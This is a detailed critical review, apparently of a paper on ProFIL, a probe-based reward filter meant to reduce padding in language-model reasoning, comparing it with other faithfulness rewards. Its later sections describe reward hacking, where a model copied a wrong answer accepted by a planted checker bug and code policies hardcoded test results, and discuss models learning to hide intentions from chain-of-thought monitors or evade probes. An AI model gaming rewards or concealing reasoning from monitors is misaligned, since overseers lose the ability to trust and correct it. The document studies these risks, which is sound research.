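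On GSM8K, the policy trained with ProFIL solved 415 of 500 problems, against 389 for plain GRPO. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, and a direct comparison of the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.04.

It is hard to see how the filter could have caused this gain. GSM8K's training threshold is 0.5, and only 7 of the 500 test chains from plain GRPO have a pooled score that high, so by the end of training the filter would have had almost nothing to remove. Padding may have been more common earlier in the run, when filtering it could have improved the policy, or the two runs may have differed by chance. The 19 per cent drop in length is hard to attribute to the filter for the same reason. More runs with different seeds would help show whether the filter caused either change.

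The LiveCodeBench result depends on how one measures accuracy. During training, Parekh and Goyal sampled four answers per problem every 20 updates. The baseline run's best score was 0.30, at update 320, and ProFIL's was 0.37, at update 440. Their main results table shows these peaks. When the final policies answered each of the 131 test problems once with greedy decoding, the baseline scored 0.214 (28 correct) and ProFIL scored 0.183 (24 correct).

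The peaks are the weaker evidence, because the highest of more than twenty noisy readings tends to overstate what a model can do. The ProFIL checkpoint at update 440 also appears in the simulation of an adaptive threshold, with an accuracy of 18 per cent. If that is the same policy, its best sampled score was twice its greedy score, and the difference in decoding alone would not normally produce such a large gap. Parekh and Goyal describe the peak as training telemetry and claim an accuracy gain only for the peak.

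A loss of four correct answers could easily be due to chance, so the greedy result isn't good evidence of harm. But the data are compatible with both no effect on accuracy and a loss of several percentage points, so they are too imprecise to support the paper's further inference that the removed text never contributed to the answers.

### Changing the cutoff

The choice of η could have produced the result, so Parekh and Goyal repeated the count at four lower cutoffs. The table gives the number of chains at or above each cutoff, first for plain GRPO and then for ProFIL.

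| Cutoff η | GSM8K (of 500) | LiveCodeBench (of 131) | MMLU-Redux (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 → 24 | 64 → 53 | 18 → 15 |
| 0.10 | 19 → 16 | 59 → 47 | 15 → 12 |
| 0.20 | 11 → 6 | 55 → 35 | 11 → 10 |
| 0.50 | 7 → 2 | 43 → 17 | 9 → 9 |
| 0.90 | 3 → 0 | 35 → 10 | 8 → 4 |

ProFIL never has more flagged chains than plain GRPO. The two are tied on MMLU-Redux at a cutoff of 0.5, although the caption to the published sweep lists a lower ratio for ProFIL at every cutoff in every domain.

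The direction of the effect is stable across cutoffs, but its size varies. On LiveCodeBench the reduction is 17 per cent at a cutoff of 0.05, 36 per cent at 0.2, 60 per cent at 0.5 and 72 per cent at 0.9. The headline cutoff of 0.9 gives the largest relative reduction of the five in all three domains. According to the sweep's caption, the paper's default is 0.5, where the reductions are 71 per cent on GSM8K, 60 per cent on LiveCodeBench and zero on MMLU-Redux.

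In the LiveCodeBench column, the number of chains scoring 0.9 or more fell by 25, while the number scoring between 0.05 and 0.9 rose from 29 to 43. More than half of the net movement out of the top range therefore went to the middle rather than the bottom. At a cutoff of 0.2, the training threshold for this domain, ProFIL's policy still produces 35 flagged chains.

### Penalising length instead

A policy might score lower only because it writes less. To test this, Parekh and Goyal trained a third LiveCodeBench policy without the probe and subtracted 0.000025 from its reward for every character, so a chain of 12,000 characters lost 0.30.

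| LiveCodeBench policy | Ratio | Flagged chains | Correct answers (greedy) | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.267 | 35 | 28 | 12,382 |
| Length penalty | 0.374 | 49 | 30 | 11,349 |
| ProFIL | 0.076 | 10 | 24 | 11,875 |

Shorter chains alone don't explain ProFIL's low ratio, because the penalised policy wrote the shortest chains and had the highest ratio. Parekh and Goyal also sorted the chains from plain GRPO and ProFIL into five groups by length, and ProFIL had the lower ratio in every group.

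It is less certain that the penalty made padding worse, because the control's confidence interval, from 0.296 to 0.459, overlaps the baseline's, and the control is a single run with one penalty strength. The two policies trained without the filter differ by 14 flagged chains, which gives a rough idea of how much such runs can vary. ProFIL's policy has 25 fewer flagged chains than the nearer of the two, so chance is a less likely explanation for its result.

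A length penalty could raise the surplus share, because it rewards cutting the derivation as much as cutting the repetition. If a chain has ten steps before its commitment point and five after it, and the policy learns to drop five of the first ten, the surplus share rises from a third to a half.

This penalty also applied to wrong answers. Suppose all eight rollouts fail, four of them with 10,000 characters and four with 14,000. Their rewards are −0.25 and −0.35. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1, so the policy learned to write less even on problems it couldn't solve at all. A fairer control would have penalised only correct rollouts, because ProFIL can remove reward only from those.

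Other forms of length pressure have had varied effects. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models with a hard token limit, a target length in the prompt, or a reward for responses shorter than the rest of their group. They measured faithfulness by how much a chain of thought helps another model predict the policy's answers to similar questions. The score is the share of the gap to perfect prediction that the chain closes. For example, if the chain raises the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the score is 33 per cent.

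The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. But in one setting the group-relative reward, which never favours a wrong answer for being short, cut the chains by 65 per cent and raised the score from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent. So one failed penalty on one model is weak evidence against length penalties in general.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that the losses came mainly from policies that answered less consistently, and correlated only weakly with how much the reasoning was shortened. One of their models originally based its judgments of diabetes risk almost entirely on a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning presented glucose as the main risk factor. After training with a target length, the reasoning still did so, but the answers no longer reliably followed glucose, and the score on that task dropped from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. Neither ProFIL's probe nor a count of padding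 would detect such a change. Sampling several answers to each question before and after training would be a way to look for it that takes little compute.

Parekh and Goyal ran another control that used steering instead of training, and concluded that training, not the probe's signal alone, produces the reduction. But steering had almost no room to lower the ratio, which in this experiment was already 0.080 without steering, close to the 0.076 of the policy trained with ProFIL. Testing whether steering could replace training would require starting from a policy with a lot of padding, such as the plain GRPO policy, whose ratio was 0.267.

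### What disappeared from the text

Training with the filter removed most of the high-scoring cluster of programming chains that plain GRPO produces. Parekh and Goyal illustrate the change with a problem about the largest difference between an odd and an even character count. The baseline policy wrote 9,883 characters, returned several times to whether the result could be negative, and scored 0.995. ProFIL's policy wrote 2,274 characters and scored 0.075. Both programs were correct. This was the sharpest contrast among 14 candidates.

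In much of the high cluster, the policy worked out a solution and then went through it again in a new section under a heading such as "Approach", "Solution" or "Explanation". Such headings appeared in 31 of the 43 high-scoring baseline chains (72 per cent), in 2 of the 72 low-scoring ones, and in none of the 131 chains from ProFIL's policy.

Parekh and Goyal take this as confirmation that the probe detects commitment itself. But a probe that had only learned to recognise the headings would have had the same effect, and the counts give some reason to take that possibility seriously. The 43 high-scoring chains match the number that scored 0.5 or above in the sweep, and 12 of them had no such headings. At the same cutoff, ProFIL's policy has 17 high-scoring chains, all without headings. High-scoring chains without headings did not become rarer, so the whole reduction at that cutoff corresponds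 to the loss of chains with headings.

Losing that format may still be an improvement, since the filter should discourage presenting a finished solution a second time. It is unclear whether the policy dropped the repeated content or only its headings. One could delete only the headings from the baseline chains and run the probe again. If the scores stayed high, the probe would be responding to more than the format.

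High-scoring baseline chains were more often correct (about 33 per cent in the top third by score, 9 per cent in the bottom third), so Parekh and Goyal call the padding a "confidence ritual" that the model adds to problems it already knows how to solve. Their figures support only a weaker claim, since the correlation between score and correctness is 0.24 and about two-thirds of the chains in the top third were wrong. Some of that correlation is also expected, because the labels mark surplus steps only in chains that contain a correct answer.

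### Judges without access to the probe

Because the same probe shaped the training and measured the outcome, the ratio could fall without any improvement that a reader would notice. Parekh and Goyal therefore had a language model, which saw no probe scores or labels, judge 100 LiveCodeBench rollouts from each policy against a written description of faithful reasoning. It rated 49% of the baseline's rollouts as strictly faithful (confidence interval 39% to 59%) and 73% of ProFIL's (64% to 81%).

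The judge's ratings are the best evidence that the change goes beyond the probe's own scores, but they also suggest a smaller effect. The judge rated 27 per cent of rollouts from ProFIL's policy unfaithful, down from 51 per cent. That is a reduction of about half, whereas the probe's measure fell by 72 per cent.

It is unclear which model Parekh and Goyal used as the judge. The first version of their paper and the ICML abstract name Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the revision's main text names GPT-4.1. The revision's appendix still names Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with identical rates and intervals, so one of the names is probably a mistake.

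If it was GPT-4.1, *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) provides direct evidence about its reliability. The study took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a version that didn't follow. When GPT-4.1 checked only that step against the preceding ones, it caught 82.7 per cent of the replacements and wrongly rejected 11.4 per cent of the original steps. When it checked whole solutions, it reported an error in 54.9 per cent of the unaltered ones. It and the two other judges in the study also overrated incomplete solutions, giving an average completeness rating of about 3 out of 4 even when 70 per cent of the middle steps had been deleted.

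If the judge raises false alarms of this sort equally often for both policies, they would make a real difference between the policies look smaller, but would not create one. They would be a problem if the judge tended to flag repeated headings regardless of the quality of the reasoning under them. Because the judge is lenient about gaps in reasoning, it might also fail to detect that ProFIL's policy had started to leave out steps that a reader needs.

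The levels of 49 and 73 per cent also depend on the choice of judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three automatic classifiers to check whether the same 10,276 reasoning texts, in which models had followed a planted hint, acknowledged the hint. The classifiers rated 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent of the texts as faithful. They also ranked the twelve models differently, and one model came first under one classifier and seventh under another. A comparison between two policies under one judge is more reliable than either level, but it is worth repeating with a second judge because rankings can change with the judge.

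Parekh and Goyal used a second judge for a different task. It compared two anonymous rollouts in random order, one from each policy, and chose the one with more padding relative to its length. It chose the baseline's rollout in 71 per cent of pairs on GSM8K, 72 per cent on ToolUse, 58 per cent on MMLU-Redux and 57 per cent on LiveCodeBench. A figure of 50 per cent would mean no difference. For the policy trained with the length penalty, the figure was 51 per cent.

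The judge's preferences across domains nearly reverse the probe's pattern. LiveCodeBench shows the clearest fall in the ratio, but the judge's preference there is the weakest, at 57 per cent, which is within the range of chance even if the judge compared all 131 pairs. On GSM8K the judge's preference is strong, although the probe flagged only three baseline chains. The strict cutoff could explain the GSM8K result, since a judge can notice moderate padding that scores below 0.9.

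On LiveCodeBench, the preference may be weak because few chains changed. Most baseline chains already had low scores, so the judge would have had little to choose between in most pairs. The first judge's ratings show a similarly weak preference. If we pair the 100 baseline rollouts it rated with the 100 ProFIL rollouts at random, and break ties by coin toss, the baseline rollout is the worse one in 62 per cent of pairs.

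## Rewards that test behaviour instead, and the case for keeping probes out of training

ProFIL's probe predicts the outcome of a test in which the model is made to stop reasoning and answer. An experimenter could also run this test during training, and several groups in 2026 built tests of this kind into the reward, none of which needs a trained probe. Some remove or suppress part of the reasoning and measure the effect on the answer, while others give the reasoning to a second model to check.

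### Rewarding reasoning that changes the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure how much an answer depends on the reasoning before it. They cut the chain of thought after k tokens, make the model answer, and record the probability pₖ of its final answer. Their score, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), compares each pₖ with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

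CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. To save computation during training, Yu and colleagues cut the chain at only ten evenly spaced points.

Suppose the final answer has a probability of 0.1 at the first four cut points and 0.95 at the other six. Each of the first four contributes a divergence of 0.62 (with logarithms to base 2) and the rest contribute 0, so CIR is 0.25. If the policy drops most of the text that follows the derivation, so that only the last two points have a probability of 0.95, CIR doubles to 0.50. ProFIL also aims to cut this kind of text. But CIR would also be 0.50 if the policy moved that text in front of the derivation instead of dropping it.

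CIR rewards causal faithfulness. A companion score, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is closer to logical faithfulness. A second model, GPT-4o mini, receives the reasoning with any explicit statement of the answer removed, and answers once with the original question and once without the question. SR is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they differ. The test is lenient because reasoning that leads GPT-4o mini to the same wrong answer both times also scores 1.

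Training with a verifier alone often lowered both scores. When Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 puzzle and calculation tasks, CIR fell on 19 and SR on 17. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, models trained to answer without reasoning were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average, so the reasoning had apparently contributed nothing.

Adding either score to the verifier's reward, with a weight of 1, raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. A rise in the rewarded score is weak evidence of improvement, for the same reason that a fall in ProFIL's probe score is. Rewarding CIR also generally raised SR, and rewarding SR generally raised CIR, which is more convincing because the two scores test different things. A policy could inflate SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues also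 removed paraphrases of the question.

Because the bonus is simply added, a wrong answer can still receive it. On a problem the policy always gets wrong, only CIR or SR distinguishes one rollout from another.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, pay their bonus only for correct decisions. Their policy, based on Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation among several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The reward is

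r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where "correct" is 1 or 0, and dep is 1 if the complete reasoning leads to a different decision from the same reasoning cut off partway. This also targets causal faithfulness, and it costs only one extra decision per rollout.

Since there are only two possible decisions, a correct final decision can differ from the earlier one only if the earlier one was wrong. The bonus therefore gives the policy more reward for being wrong partway through than for being right at both points. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct and two of them earn the bonus, standard GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and gives −0.58 to the six that were right at both points.

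In practice, the bonus did not increase the policy's dependence on its reasoning. Mendi and Bent measured this dependence by comparing the effect of cutting the reasoning in half with that of replacing it with neutral filler of the same length. In the untrained model, cutting changed 27.7 per cent of decisions and filler changed 40.3 per cent. The 12.6-point difference is the effect of what the first half contains, rather than of the presence of text. The difference was smaller in all six training runs, at 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points with the bonus and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 without it. The average was less than 6 points higher with the bonus, a small gap compared with the 18-point spread among the runs without it.

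Mendi and Bent's explanation is that disrupting the reasoning pushes the model towards speaking almost every time, whatever the reasoning contained. A policy can then earn the bonus by depending on whether a reasoning passage is present, without depending more on its content. CIR may share this weakness, because it also removes text without a filler control.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found another problem with removal as a test. When a planted hint had changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases, against 54.3 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. But removing the reasoning shifted Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's, so a test based on removal would have ranked Qwen as less faithful. A comparison of two models can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to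 check such a score against other evidence before rewarding it.

### Suppressing tokens instead of removing them

Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, leave the text in place and reduce the model's attention to it. Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. Their method adds a negative number, the mask, to the attention scores of all reasoning tokens, which makes the answer less likely. It then adjusts the mask over 200 optimisation steps to make the answer likely again. The reasoning tokens that need their attention restored are the ones the answer depends on. The reward is

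r = outcome + average of (m / −0.4)

where the outcome is 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, m is an entry of the optimised mask, and −0.4 is the value at which every entry starts.

According to the paper's description, the reward measures how strongly the tokens have to be restored, but the printed formula does the opposite. An entry still at −0.4 counts as 1 and a fully restored entry counts as 0, so if four in ten entries return to 0 and the rest stay put, the formula gives 0.6 instead of 0.4. Either the description or the formula must be wrong. As printed, the formula favours text that the answer does not need.

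Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's chains of thought became 44 per cent shorter on GSM8K and 46 per cent shorter on MMLU, while accuracy over four attempts per problem hardly changed. Höth and colleagues think a chain of thought must influence the answer to be faithful, but that this influence alone is not enough. They leave testing whether faithfulness improved to future work. They also warn that the reward may suppress the phrases a model uses when it abandons a wrong line of reasoning.

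The method takes much more compute than ProFIL. For a group of eight rollouts, it needs 1,600 optimisation steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the model, while ProFIL needs eight forward passes.

### Checking each sentence with another model

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in a different sense from the three that Parekh and Goyal distinguish. Its models answer questions about a supplied passage, and their reasoning is faithful if it agrees with that passage. A separate model, HHEM-2.1, checks each sentence of the reasoning against the passage. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets −1. If it is right, each sentence gets +1 if the passage supports it and −1 if not, minus penalties for repetition.

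The penalties are needed because a policy can otherwise earn reward by writing sentences that agree with the passage but add nothing. This resembles the padding that ProFIL tries to remove, except that here the reward itself encourages it. Nie and colleagues deduct 0.2 for the first supported sentence that nearly repeats an earlier one, 0.4 for the next repetition of the same sentence, and so on until the deduction cancels the +1.

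When the checker rejects a sentence, the method also goes back to the text before that sentence and has the policy continue again, so training can compare two continuations of the same beginning. This resampling appears to matter more than the sentence rewards. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the share of answers that agreed with the passage was 66.2 per cent before training, 77.3 per cent after plain GRPO and 79.8 per cent with the full method. With the full method without resampling, it was 67.2 per cent.

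When the model answered questions about news articles correctly, the share of unsupported sentences in its reasoning also fell, from 21.0 to 7.5 per cent. The judge, Qwen3-32B, had not supplied the reward. A supported sentence can still have no influence on the answer, so the method does not measure causal faithfulness.

Training Qwen3-1.7B took 29.3 GPU-hours with this method and 35.6 with plain GRPO. Although the method checks every sentence, it used less compute because the policy generated only about an eighth as many tokens. The table compares the extra work that each reward requires.

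| Reward | Sense of faithfulness | Extra work for each rollout |
|---|---|---|
| ProFIL's probe | Temporal | One forward pass through a frozen model, plus labels before training |
| CIR | Causal, partly temporal | The answer's probability at ten cut points |
| SR | Close to logical | Two answers from GPT-4o mini |
| Mendi and Bent's bonus | Causal | One decision from shortened reasoning |
| AtManRL | Causal (a necessary condition) | 200 optimisation steps |
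| Nie and colleagues' checks | Agreement with a supplied passage | One check per sentence, sometimes a new continuation |

### What a probe adds

Forced answering itself is the obvious alternative to ProFIL's probe. Using it at every boundary of the 11-step GSM8K chain would take 11 forced answers of up to 64 tokens each, for a total of up to 704 tokens. That is probably more than an average GSM8K chain contains, so the probe takes much less compute.

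However, the filter does not need the exact commitment point. At a threshold of 0.5, a perfect probe removes a rollout if the correct answer was available by the middle of the chain, and a single forced answer at the midpoint tests almost the same thing. The two differ only if the model reaches the correct answer early but loses it by the midpoint, for instance after a lucky guess. In that case the later reasoning was useful, so it is better to keep the rollout. At a threshold of 0.2, the forced answer would come after 80 per cent of the steps.

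This shortcut is less attractive in programming, where the forced answer is a whole program that the verifier has to run. ProFIL's published controls are a length penalty and steering, so it is unknown whether the probe does better than one well-placed forced answer.

A small test of reward hacking on arithmetic shows why such comparisons matter. The experimenter used GRPO to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on expressions such as 25 − 12 + 8. They planted a bug in the checker so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus, which is 45 in this example. The prompt showed this wrong answer as coming from a previous attempt. Within about five updates, the model stopped calculating and copied the wrong answer every time.

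A linear probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But a simple string match between the answer and the number in the prompt made no errors, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. In a further run, the checker also required several lines of working. The model calculated honestly, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. It did not learn to disguise copying with invented steps, a behaviour against which a probe might have been useful. Each result comes from a single training run.

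The result should carry over to other cases where the unwanted behaviour is visible in the output and someone knows what to look for, but not to RLFR, where checking a claim takes a web search. It also provides little evidence about hacks that nobody has anticipated, since the string match worked only because the experimenter knew about the number in the prompt. Someone also has to recognise the first examples before a probe can be trained on labelled hacks, although the probe may then detect variants that a string match would miss.

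ProFIL's programming results may be more like the arithmetic test than like RLFR. A search for section headings such as "Approach" and "Solution" would have flagged most of the high-scoring baseline chains and almost none of the low-scoring ones. A useful control would be to train a policy with a filter on those headings instead of the probe.

A probe that reads a frozen model is a function of the text alone, so in principle a classifier without access to activations could match it. Mendi and Bent's probe predicted the policy's decision before the reasoning began with an AUROC of 0.664, while a baseline classifier using word frequencies in the prompt reached 0.631. They concluded that there was little sign of a decision at that point beyond what could be predicted from the prompt. ProFIL's AUROCs would be easier to interpret alongside a similar baseline.

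### The case for keeping a measure out of training

Mendi and Bent deliberately left their probes out of the reward to avoid directly optimising the audit. This proved useful when the bonus failed. For the untrained model and for the policies trained with and without the bonus, the probes could barely decode the decision before the reasoning but decoded it almost perfectly afterwards. No run had rewarded a change in the probe scores, so they are independent evidence that the bonus had not changed when the policy decided. If the reward had included the probes, a better score could have meant either better reasoning or a policy that had adapted to the probes.

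A similar argument applies to reasoning text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that chains of thought, like activations, may contain information that training rewards the model for leaving out of its final output, such as an intention to misbehave. The chain of thought may no longer show this information if training also rewards the model for leaving it out of its reasoning.

OpenAI treats grading chains of thought as an error. It accidentally gave graders (language models whose scores feed into the reward) access to the chains of thought in some training of its recent models, then investigated the consequences. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls the accident bad news but mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that monitorability had not suffered.

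Reinforcement learning may affect monitorability even when no grader reads the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at the frontier scales of the time. But the company has since found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than its predecessor, so the earlier result may not hold for newer models.

### The case for training on internal signals

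In the summary on Goodfire's website, Prasad and colleagues argue that supervision is most expensive for the behaviours people most want to improve, such as factual accuracy and honest acknowledgement of uncertainty. The probes remained useful after training, and they take this as a sign that training on a probe need not ruin it, though they call it only a first data point.

The same summary also describes an ambition to use interpretability as a test set for model behaviour. A test set loses its value once developers train on it. To do both, a developer would need separate probes for training and testing, and even those might fail together if they relied on the same features.

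The two positions are easy to reconcile when a property is too expensive to check across millions of training responses but can be checked in a final test. RLFR, for example, trained on probe scores and then used Gemini with web search to check the held-out answers.

The conflict is real when the probe is the only measure, as it might be for an intention that a model never writes down. The arguments for and against training on the probe are both strongest in this case. No other training signal is available, but nobody could tell afterwards whether the behaviour had improved or the model had learned to evade the probe.

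### Applying both arguments to ProFIL

ProFIL is one of the easier cases for the argument about independent checks, because evaluators can use forced answering to measure post-commitment text without the probe. They would therefore still have a test after the probe is used in training, and could compute the performativity ratio for both policies from fresh forced answers.

The objection to grading chains of thought is harder to dismiss. The filter withholds reward because of what the reasoning contains, even though, as Parekh and Goyal emphasise, the policy never sees the probe score or an instruction to be concise. The filter doesn't target admissions of misconduct, so it gives the policy no direct incentive to hide them. But information useful to a monitor may come after the commitment point. For example, a policy might write code that passes the tests and then remark that it would fail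 on negative inputs, which the tests do not cover. The remark does not help produce the answer, so ProFIL's rule labels it 1. A single remark would rarely push a long chain over the threshold, but a policy that learns to stop as soon as it has working code will also stop making such remarks.

The policy could also lower its score by making the answer harder to extract. If it leaves an intermediate result out of the text, the frozen base model may not give the answer until later, and fewer steps will count as surplus. The probe would then give a better score to reasoning that is harder for a person to follow. SR could help detect this if it stayed out of the reward. A second model would answer from each policy's reasoning with and without the question, and a drop in agreement after training with the filter would be a warning sign.

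The behavioural rewards face the same objection as the probe, because they also favour some chains of thought over others. Jia and colleagues avoid grading the chain by leaving the reward unchanged and altering the weight update. In one version, answer tokens cannot attend directly to the prompt during the update, which encourages the policy to rely on information that passes through the reasoning. One of their tasks was code repair, where a policy could cheat by hardcoding the results of the visible tests. They report that their methods made such cheating more apparent in the reasoning. Since this approach uses neither a probe nor a grader during training, developers can keep both as independent checks.
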